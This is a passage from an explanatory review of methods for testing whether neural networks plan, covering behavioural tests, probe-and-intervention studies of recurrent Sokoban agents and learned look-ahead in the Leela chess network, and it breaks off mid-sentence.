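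The agent's first move is better evidence of planning than whether it eventually arrives. Suppose the fence has a gap at each end, equally far from the agent. A distant wall blocks the path behind the left gap in one version of the level and behind the right gap in the other. Everything near the agent is the same in both. A fixed rule that uses only nearby features makes the same first move both times, so it is wrong once. If the tester counts a pair of levels only when both first moves are right, this rule scores zero, guessing scores 25 per cent and a perfect planner scores 100.

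A heuristic that recognises dead ends from a distance would also pass this test, so the tester should vary the shape and distance of the dead ends. Forced detours can also reveal that a model has learned a faulty map, as they did for the networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes.

### Changing the value of an outcome

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with animals. A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because pressing has been rewarded in the past. The classic test is outcome devaluation, and *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) explains its logic. The experimenter trains an animal to press two levers, each of which delivers a different flavour of pellet, and then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness in another place. Finally, the experimenter offers both levers again without delivering any pellets.

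An animal that predicts the outcome of each press should now prefer the lever for the other flavour, while one that relies on the past reward from each lever should show no preference, because pressing has never itself led to illness. Using two levers controls for a general loss of motivation, and withholding the pellets prevents the animal from learning their new value by pressing.

The review *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that rats tend to pass the test after moderate training or on complex tasks, but tend to keep pressing the lever out of habit after extensive training. Researchers usually associate goal-directed behaviour with model-based learning, which predicts the consequences of actions, and habits with model-free learning, which stores how much reward actions have brought. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that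 some recent accounts instead attribute habits to repetition. An animal that fails the test may therefore be relying on past reward or on repetition.

Latent learning is the reverse of devaluation. An animal explores a place before there is any reward and later uses what it learned to reach one. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives an internal model of the environment as one plausible explanation.

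To run a devaluation test on an artificial agent, the tester needs a way to tell it an item's new value. The input could show each item's current value, or an agent with memory could encounter the devalued item elsewhere. The Sokoban agents have fixed rewards, so a tester could change what they value only by training them further, which would also change the network being tested.

### The two-step task

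The two-step task applies the same idea to a long series of choices. In one version, a player chooses between two rockets. Rocket A flies to planet X 70 per cent of the time and to planet Y otherwise, while rocket B has the reverse odds. Each planet offers a further choice, with a chance of reward that drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

The informative rounds are the ones where a rocket goes to its less usual planet. Suppose the player takes rocket A, lands on Y and wins, and so raises its estimate of the chance of winning on Y from 0.5 to 0.6. Its estimate for X stays at 0.5. A planner now calculates:

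- rocket A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- rocket B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

It therefore switches to rocket B. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to take rocket A again, because it has just won with A.

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows through simulations that the player's winnings in the original task do not reveal which of these strategies it uses. In similar simulations by Akam and colleagues, the planner won 55.7 per cent of rounds and the model-free learner 55.8 per cent. Researchers therefore look at when the player repeats its choice.

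An agent can produce even this pattern without planning. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learned a fixed response to each of the four possible results of a round, such as "after a win on planet Y, take rocket B". It produced the planner's pattern without predicting where either rocket would go. A second agent estimated which planet was currently better and had a fixed choice of rocket for each planet. It also behaved very much like a planner.

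*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that occasionally reverses which rocket usually goes to which planet, which makes these rules fail. After a reversal, "win on Y, take B" sends the player to the wrong planet. A longer list of rules that also used the rockets' recent destinations could still succeed.

These alternatives affect how to interpret the results from neural networks. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports that a recurrent network trained with a model-free algorithm showed the planner's pattern on a modified two-step task. In each episode, one randomly chosen state was worth more than the other, so the network might have inferred which state was worth more and applied a fixed response. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found signs of model-based choice in the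 language model GPT-3, which received the task as text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes what success on the task shows about Centaur, a language model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, including the two-step task. A model that predicts planners well could reproduce their choices without planning.

### What a model assumes when it learns a new task

A planner also needs to predict the effects of its actions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has learned a particular description of the world by giving it small new tasks. The test is called an inductive-bias probe because "inductive bias" refers to the assumptions that guide a learner when its data leave several answers open.

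Suppose a model has learned to predict the moves of a walker on a line with five positions, starting from position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on 100 labelled sequences, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If the model uses positions, it should give the same label to sequences that end at the same position, including sequences it has not seen labelled, and should often give different labels to sequences that end at different positions. The probe scores these two properties separately because a model that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on the first. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

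On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for telling positions apart, even though its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM did better, at 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same design without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves, and predicting a legal move requires only knowing which moves are allowed.

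The best-known result concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. To find out what law the model was using, they fitted formulas to its predictions for five random samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them depended on a single mass and ignored distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

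Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had heuristics for particular tasks. Training on many solar systems did not prevent this. They all posed the same problem, predicting the next position, which a network can solve without calculating a force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the input format. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and did so poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the inputs during training. When their network was given the last 100 positions, its internal activity closely encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse, as in Johannes Kepler's description of orbits. When it was given only the last two, it encoded the force much more accurately. The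 network with the longer history made better predictions.

They did not run the inductive-bias probe on these networks, so their result does not directly overturn the earlier one. But it shows that a network can fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned another compact description of orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that a tester has to specify a world model in advance. Passing the test would not show that a network plans, either, since it can predict orbits without choosing any actions.

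### Planning without generalisation, and the reverse

Because MuZero's search is built in, researchers can switch it off and measure what it contributes. Hamrick and colleagues did this on eight tasks, including Sokoban and a small version of Go. On a scale from 0 for an untrained agent to 100 for full MuZero, agents that searched during training but not during the test had a median score of 90, so search mainly helped the agents learn. Searching only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

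Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new mazes. More search helped only slightly, and too much lowered the scores. They then replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator of the game. This helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but the scores levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes.

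A perfect simulator was not enough because MuZero searches only a limited number of steps ahead and then relies on a learned estimate of how good each position is. If that estimate is wrong in unfamiliar mazes, the search will choose bad moves even when it predicts their immediate effects correctly. If the estimate is right, the agent may not need much search.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger benefit for agents trained on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested on new levels.

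| Agent | Average score on new levels (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| No model | 0.36 |
| Learns a model but does not plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own future internal states | 0.64 |

Learning a model accounted for nearly two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over the agent with no model. Extra training in prediction hardly helped agents trained on ten levels per game, but it helped a great deal when they trained on 100 or more.

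New goals were harder than new levels. After learning ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, MuZero succeeded in 97.6 per cent of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5 per cent at new ones. The agent without a model succeeded in 6.8 per cent of attempts at the new tasks. Planning helped, but Anand and colleagues suspect that the world model was biased towards the training tasks.

The CoinRun agents trained on the most levels, by contrast, completed nearly all new ones without any clear sign of look-ahead. Success on new levels is therefore poor evidence of planning when simple rules work on most of them.

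### Why heuristics can pass any finite test

A long enough list of rules could give a good move for every situation in any finite set of tests. So passing tests cannot prove that an agent plans, though passing some sets of tests makes it hard to believe that the agent only follows such a list.

An empty eight-by-eight Sokoban board allows about 24 trillion placements of a player, four boxes and four targets, even without inner walls. The larger network solved almost all unseen levels with only about two million parameters, so it cannot have stored a move for every position. It could still have learned a small set of rules that each cover many positions.

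Such rules become a less plausible explanation when an agent passes kinds of test that its training did not prepare it for. Gradient descent strengthens a rule if it improves performance in training, so it is unlikely to produce one for a situation that never occurs there. If one planning procedure predicts the results of several such tests, explaining them by heuristics requires assuming a set of rules that happens to cover them all.

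An agent's errors also help show whether it plans or relies on heuristics. A planner that looks a limited number of steps ahead should fail when the consequences of a move lie beyond that limit, whatever the level looks like. An agent that relies on recognising familiar patterns should also fail on short problems that look unfamiliar.

### A protocol for one agent

Suppose a recurrent agent has trained on 10,000 grid mazes, each containing a red and a blue item. The input shows the whole maze and the current value of each item. The agent loses one point per step, and the maze ends when it picks up either item. A tester could proceed in this order:

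1. Compare the agent's scores on training mazes and on 1,000 new ones with those of random play. If it does well only on the training mazes, it has probably memorised them, and there is little point in continuing.
2. Program a few simple rules that match most of its moves, such as "go to the nearest item". Use these rules to find mazes where they and a planner would choose differently.
3. Run pairs of mazes that differ only in a distant wall, and count the pairs in which both first moves are right.
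4. Change the items' values. Suppose the red item is worth 30 points and is 25 steps away, while the blue one is worth 20 and is 8 steps away. The blue item is better, by 12 points to 5. If the red item's value rises to 40, it becomes better, by 15 points to 12. The rule "take the more valuable item" chooses red both times, and "take the nearer item" chooses blue both times.
5. Repeat the paired mazes after several idle steps, then in larger mazes.
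6. Fine-tune a copy of the agent on a few walks with a random label for each final square, and check whether other walks to the same square get the same label. This comes last because it changes the network.

The tester should write down in advance what each hypothesis predicts.

| Test | Memorised routes | Heuristics | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mazes | Near random play | Good where the rules apply | Good |
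| Pairs with a distant wall | Few pairs right | Few right beyond the rules' range | Most right, up to some distance |
| Changed values | Same route as before | Follows value or distance alone | Switches when the better total changes |
| Idle steps | No gain | Little gain, or a gain unrelated to look-ahead | Gain mainly where the wall is far away |
| Larger mazes | Failure | Errors depend on unfamiliar shapes | Errors depend on distance |

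The fine-tuning test is not in the table because it checks for a map, which a planner needs but a heuristic could also use.

Results may be mixed. Suppose the agent gets 90 per cent of pairs right when the wall is up to six steps away and almost none when it is further. If five idle steps extend this range to nine steps, and the shape of the dead ends makes no difference, limited planning is the better explanation. If the range stays at six and the agent fails on short dead ends with unfamiliar shapes, it has more likely learned to recognise the dead ends that were common in training.

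## Finding plans inside a network: the Sokoban studies

Behavioural tests do not show how a network chooses a move. Two research teams with one member in common have looked inside the recurrent Sokoban agents that Guez and colleagues designed. They read plans from the agents' internal activity, changed those plans to see whether the agents' behaviour changed to match, and traced the calculations that produce the plans.

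### A memory laid out like the board

Both teams mainly studied the larger of Guez and colleagues' two networks, whose three layers run three times before each move. Each run through the three layers is called a tick. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and these carry over between ticks and between moves. A channel is one of those 32 numbers taken across all the squares, so it is in effect a map of the board with one value per square.

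At each tick, a layer updates the numbers for each square using those of the square and its eight neighbours. The weights for this update form small grids called kernels, and the layer applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. Each tick also uses a rough summary of the whole board, but detailed information spreads only about one square per layer.

Bush and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train their network for 250 million moves on the 900,000 unfiltered levels. The trained network solved 97.3 per cent of new unfiltered levels.

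### Reading a plan with probes

To look for a plan, Bush and colleagues first had to guess its form. Their guess was that the network predicts, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either prediction can also be "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the experimenters let it finish each level and recorded its moves.

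They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a specified piece of information from a network's internal activity. Each probe takes the 32 numbers *g* that one layer holds for a square and gives every possible answer *k* a score,

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*,

by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. With five answers and 32 numbers, a probe has 160 weights, far too few to work out a route through a level by itself.

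Suppose a square has only two numbers, 0.9 and −0.2, and the probe's weights are 2 and 0 for "right" and −1 and 1 for "never". Then "right" scores 1.8 and "never" scores −1.1. Since "right" scores higher, the probe predicts that the agent will push a box to the right from this square.

Bush and colleagues compared these probes with others that received the raw board instead of the network's activity, and scored both with F1. A probe's F1 score is high only if it finds most of the true cases of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the right answer for most squares is "never". The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four directions.

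| Input to the probe | Box pushes | Agent's arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer's activity at the square | 0.91–0.93 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Raw board, the square alone | 0–0.31 | 0–0.23 |
| Raw board, the square and its neighbours | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.35 |

The raw-board probes are a weak baseline, since no formula this simple could trace a route across nine squares. The comparison shows that the network has already predicted the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show how the network uses those predictions. Giving the probes the network's activity at neighbouring squares helped little, so the network stores its predictions about a square mostly at that square's own position.

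A plan could also be a list of moves in order, such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes had 10,240 weights but did only modestly better than probes trained on the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares on the board, without explicitly storing when to follow them.

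### How the plan improves

Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, so the network ran for 15 ticks on an unchanged board. They read the plan after each tick. On average, the plan's arrows matched the agent's eventual moves better as the ticks passed.

In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have sealed the corridor with the agent on the wrong side. Over the next few ticks, the arrows moved to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, the early plan sent two boxes to the same target, although only one of them could reach any other target. The network then redirected that box.

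Consistent with this, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that its network, which has the same design, sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five moves. When a circle began, the F1 score of the network's plan for the boxes averaged 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at similar times in other levels, and it then improved faster than usual. Giving the network six idle steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those networks often stood still instead of circling. Training had apparently rewarded the agent for delaying while its plan was poor.

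The plans also appear in training at about the same time as the benefit from extra idle steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve with five idle steps but not without them. Copies with better-formed plans gained more from the idle steps. But many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the results of changing the plan directly.

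### Rewriting the plan

The weights of a probe can also be used to write. To make a square read as answer *k*, Bush and colleagues added that answer's weights to the activity:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ.

In the made-up example, adding the weights for "never" changes the square's numbers to −0.1 and 0.8. The score for "right" falls to −0.2 and the score for "never" rises to 0.9. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to internal activity that tests whether behaviour changes as predicted. If the network recorded its plan without using it, the agent's behaviour would stay the same.

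The experimenters built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The intervention marked the squares of the short route as "never" and placed an arrow at the start of the long one. The experimenters counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

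| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights (%) | Random weights (%) | Box's route: probe weights (%) | Random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can make it less attractive to the agent. Their success varied greatly between sets. The evidence is therefore strong for the agent's path at every layer and for the box's route at the third layer, but much weaker for the box's route at the first. After successful interventions, the probes showed a complete new route, although the experimenters had written only one arrow on it.

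In further tests, small changes had little effect, while large ones pushed the network's activity outside its normal range and made success less likely.

### Channels that hold future moves

A probe combines all 32 numbers, so it does not show which ones matter. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected each of the 96 channels in the network with the circling habit. They found that many channels stand for a single direction. For example, if the "box right" channel has a high value on a square, the agent will push a box right from there. They classed 59 channels as path channels, which hold the future moves of the boxes, the agent or both. The other 37 mark features such as targets, indicate the next move or have no clear meaning.

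Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves from ten to about fifty steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

To test the classification, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased the values stored in chosen channels. The network could still recompute these values from the board and the other channels, but it could not keep them. Erasing the path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the others cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because the path group is larger, they also erased just 37 of its channels, chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. The stored plan is therefore important, but the network can evidently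 solve some levels by rebuilding its plan at every move.

### How routes grow, retreat and compete

Because single channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could read parts of the planning procedure directly from the kernels that connect them. Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and place the first arrows beside the boxes and targets. Others extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Bush and colleagues had already seen paths grow in both directions using their probes, and compared this to bidirectional search, in which two searches meet in the middle. The network extends many paths at once, unlike a standard search program, which extends one position at a time.

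The extension kernels contain part of a model of the game. The kernel for "box right" connects a square to the square on its right, where the box will be after the push. Walls and other obstacles add negative values that stop a path from growing through them.

When two directions compete on the same square, the short-term channels suppress each other until only the strongest remains. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a few moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

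A level of 20 by 20 squares, with a single box and target, shows these parts working together:

1. Short paths appear beside the box and the target.
2. The path at the target grows backwards, up the board. Its squares carry "push down" arrows, because the box would travel down them to reach the target.
3. At a junction, the path could continue upwards or turn left. The kernels for straight lines have larger weights than those for turns, so the upward path suppresses the turn.
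4. The upward path reaches a wall, turns along a row and reaches another wall.
5. The second wall produces a strong negative value. The same kernels that extend paths carry this value back along the row, erasing the arrows and weakening the upward path at the junction.
6. The turn at the junction is no longer suppressed. A new path grows from it and joins the one growing from the box, which completes the route.

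Other channels then convert the route into moves. They copy each push to the square behind the box, where the agent must stand, and add a path from the agent to the box. The arrow on the agent's square gives the next move. After the move, the new picture of the board erases the arrow the agent just followed.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the negative value at a wall makes the network back out of a dead-end path. When they made the value positive, the path remained and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on transitions from 512 levels in which a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative values.

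### Solving a 40-by-40 level

The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. Its layers can process a board of any size, but the final part that turns their activity into a move cannot. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* therefore replaced that part with a small probe that reads the next move. The probe agreed with the original part 77.9 per cent of the time on medium levels. With the probe, the network solved some levels that had three to four times the area of its training boards.

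The agent solved the 20-by-20 level described above but failed on versions of 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels faded as a route grew, so the route could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Routes on the training boards rarely needed to be much longer. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, without further training. The values then stayed strong over longer distances, and the agent solved the 40-by-40 level. The same change raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

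The known mechanism explains the failure, and the repair worked as the mechanism predicts, which is good evidence that the account is right. But the repair was not very selective, because it strengthened all the kernels that maintain the memory, and strengthening only those of the path channels worked less well. It was also fragile. The paper's main text gives the strengthening factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and the values elsewhere changed chaotically.

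### Evaluation or path growth

Bush and colleagues define planning as requiring an agent to evaluate its plans, but much of the evidence shows only that paths grow. A procedure that drew arrows from each box to the nearest target would also produce connected routes that improved from tick to tick, without evaluating them, and changing its arrows would change the agent's moves.

The retreat from walls is a simple kind of evaluation, because the network discards a route that cannot work. Bush and colleagues tested for a more demanding kind using levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at its far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no idle steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when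 it was fourteen. In the examples they examined, the agent's planned path grew backwards from the far end during the idle steps. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan for the nearer box changed.

They then tried to produce the same effect by intervention. On 200 similar levels, the agent solved none without idle steps. Writing a single arrow at the corridor entrance, to indicate that the agent would later walk in, often led the agent to push the nearer box out of the way and solve the level. The arrow concerned a later part of the agent's walk, but it immediately changed what the agent did with the box. A rule that sent each box to its nearest target would not respond this way. This is good evidence that the network checks one part of a plan against another.

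It is less clear whether the network compares whole plans by how good they are. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* defines "search" as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. The researchers looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. Taufeeque and colleagues later suggested that the strength of a path serves as a kind of value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network chooses the strongest path.

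If path strength is a value, it is a crude one, because the training reward penalizes every step and path strength does not measure length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

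Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimiser. That is reasonable if an optimiser can compare partial routes by roughly how promising they look, as many search programs do, but the evidence does not show this if an optimiser must explicitly score the outcome of each complete plan. The network does form alternatives, reject some because of where they lead and act on what remains, which meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning.

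Taufeeque and colleagues also explain only part of the mechanism. Their account of how the network finds a route for one box is more complete than their account of how it coordinates several. They cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an apparently irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

### When probes mislead

A probe can find information that a network contains but does not use. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a probe for the agent's own direction predicted it with an F1 score of 72 per cent, but interventions with that probe changed the agent's move as intended only 7 per cent of the time. The probe for box directions scored 86 per cent, and its interventions worked 49 per cent of the time. That figure rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success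 in any of them. Many of the failures were attempts to push a box somewhere from which it could not reach a target.

Bush and colleagues obtained higher success rates for the agent's path, above 90 per cent, but in a different test. They used purpose-built levels with two clear paths and changed several squares throughout the level. The other study changed moves in hard standard levels, where the agent often has to push a box and its own direction follows from the plan for that box. The high rates therefore show that the agent's path can control its behaviour in suitable situations, but they don't show that it does so at every move.

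The probes cause part of the difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. When the researchers changed the agent-movement channels directly, the agent's move changed in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for the best result with the probe.

A probe can also miss a plan because the researchers guessed wrong about the form the plan takes. Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design on a simplified Pac-Man game, in which the agent eats food while ghosts chase it. The probe for the agent's future directions, which had worked in Sokoban, found little. A probe limited to the squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps did better, and its readings formed connected paths. But Bush and colleagues suspect that this probe also only approximates what the network represents, because the network's paths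 seem to lead to particular objects rather than end after a fixed number of steps.

AI systems that repeated the Sokoban investigation had similar trouble. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six AI research agents the trained network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the published results. Over three runs, the group recovered an average of 75.8 per cent of 11 findings. It was better at using probes to find information in the network than at using that information to change the network's behaviour, and it missed that plans grow from both ends. Other AI systems recovered less than 20 per cent, partly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start. Chung also worked on the original study, so this is not a fully independent check, but the agents reached many of the same conclusions without being told them.

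### Other networks and other training sets

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points, and all four developed path channels and extension kernels, so the procedure was not specific to one training run. Bush and colleagues also found plans in a version with one layer run nine times and in a version with nine layers run once.

All these networks have a memory laid out like the board, which suits a game in which boxes move one square at a time. Paths in the game also have obvious starting points, at the boxes and the targets. Bush and colleagues found signs of the same kind of planning in a residual network with 24 blocks and no memory. Its plans for the boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and its plans for the agent up to about the sixteenth. But that network also keeps the layout of the board from block to block.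 Neither team examined a network without this layout, which would have to represent a route in some other way.

Neither team varied the diversity of the training levels. Their main networks all trained on the same large, unfiltered set, so the studies show that reinforcement learning can produce planning but not that variety caused it. The competition between directions had taken shape after only 19 million of 2 billion training moves, but this does not settle whether variety mattered. Each attempt at a level lasted at most 120 moves, so the network had already made at least 158,000 attempts, possibly mostly on different levels. A direct test would apply the same probes and interventions to networks trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels for the same total number of moves. If path channels and extension kernels formed only with the larger sets, variety would be the likely cause. If they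 formed with all three, the nature of the game or the design of the network would be a better explanation.

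## Networks that mix look-ahead with heuristics

A network can contain both a working look-ahead procedure and heuristics, and its output depends on how it combines them. The transformers that Ye and colleagues trained on graphs did this in a simple way, with one channel that traced links and another that counted them. Another example is a large chess network that was built to win games rather than for research.

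Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program that works like AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves, and a search written by programmers explores where they lead. Without the search, the network can choose each move after a single pass through its 15 layers, and it still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess. It might reach that level by looking ahead, or by recognising patterns such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

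### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without its search. The network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using only the activations for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it also stores information about future moves in the activations for the squares those moves involve.

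They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting both players' moves, the first move lands on g6 and the third on h4.

The first test was activation patching. The researchers ran Leela on a puzzle and on an altered copy, for example with one piece missing. They chose alterations that changed Leela's top move but hardly affected the smaller network. Then they copied the activity for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run. If this made the right move less likely, the square held information Leela needed.

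Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

Information about the third move has to reach the first move's landing square before it can affect the choice. Much of it travels through one layer-12 attention head, a unit that copies information between squares. When Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

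Other heads follow the movement of one type of piece. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked these heads from carrying information away from the third move's landing square. Blocking the heads for the piece that would be standing there lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece could do after it arrives.

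Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each square *y* the score

*s*(*y*) = (*Uh*ᵧ) · (*Vh*₁),

where *h*ᵧ is the activity at that square, *h*₁ is the activity at the first move's landing square, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices. The highest score was right in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

These results come from hard puzzles that Leela solved, so they do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of moves per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

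### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, but was still more accurate than a probe on an untrained network.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two lines whose first moves Leela rated about equally. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. A network that compares lines by what happens later would behave this way.

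But the mechanism varies with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first piece landed, and it matters more if the line ends in checkmate. Another head is more active in longer lines without a checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. There is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but weaker evidence that it evaluates whole lines.

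A newer Leela network also seems to calculate its candidate moves largely separately. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, listed the 100 internal features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7 per cent of the combined list appeared in both, though this is more than the 0.17 per cent expected by chance. The network could be using either look-ahead or heuristics in these separate calculations.

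### Correct moves that the last layers override

Changing a Sokoban agent's stored plan often changes its route. But Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026) that a correct calculation does not always decide Leela's move.

To find out which move the chess network would select if it stopped early, researchers switched off all layers after a given point and passed the remaining activity to the part that selects a move. Doing this at every layer produced a complete chess player for each one. In a tournament, the players from the middle layers had ratings of around 1,000, the one from the second-to-last layer 1,670, and the full network 2,268.

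Some of the weaker players solved puzzles that the full network got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these puzzles, using the same difficulty filter as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of its later moves in the solution a probability above 50 per cent once the preceding moves had been played. The full network could therefore continue the winning line in these puzzles, even though it did not choose the correct first move.

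The signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too, although some correct answers could be luck, since the 15 layers made different choices. Patching gave the same pattern as before, and a probe found the third move in up to 79 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved puzzles. In cases where patching had revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first, the researchers also cut the attention weight that carries information back from the third move. The right move then lost first place in 29.9 per cent of those cases. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the early answer in a substantial minority of these puzzles, and may have contributed to others by other routes.

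The solution sacrifices material in 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, and most of the right first moves that the network rejected are checks or captures. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent of cases. A separate part of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the right move higher in 97 per cent of cases.

To measure this preference for safety, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of the chess program Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated

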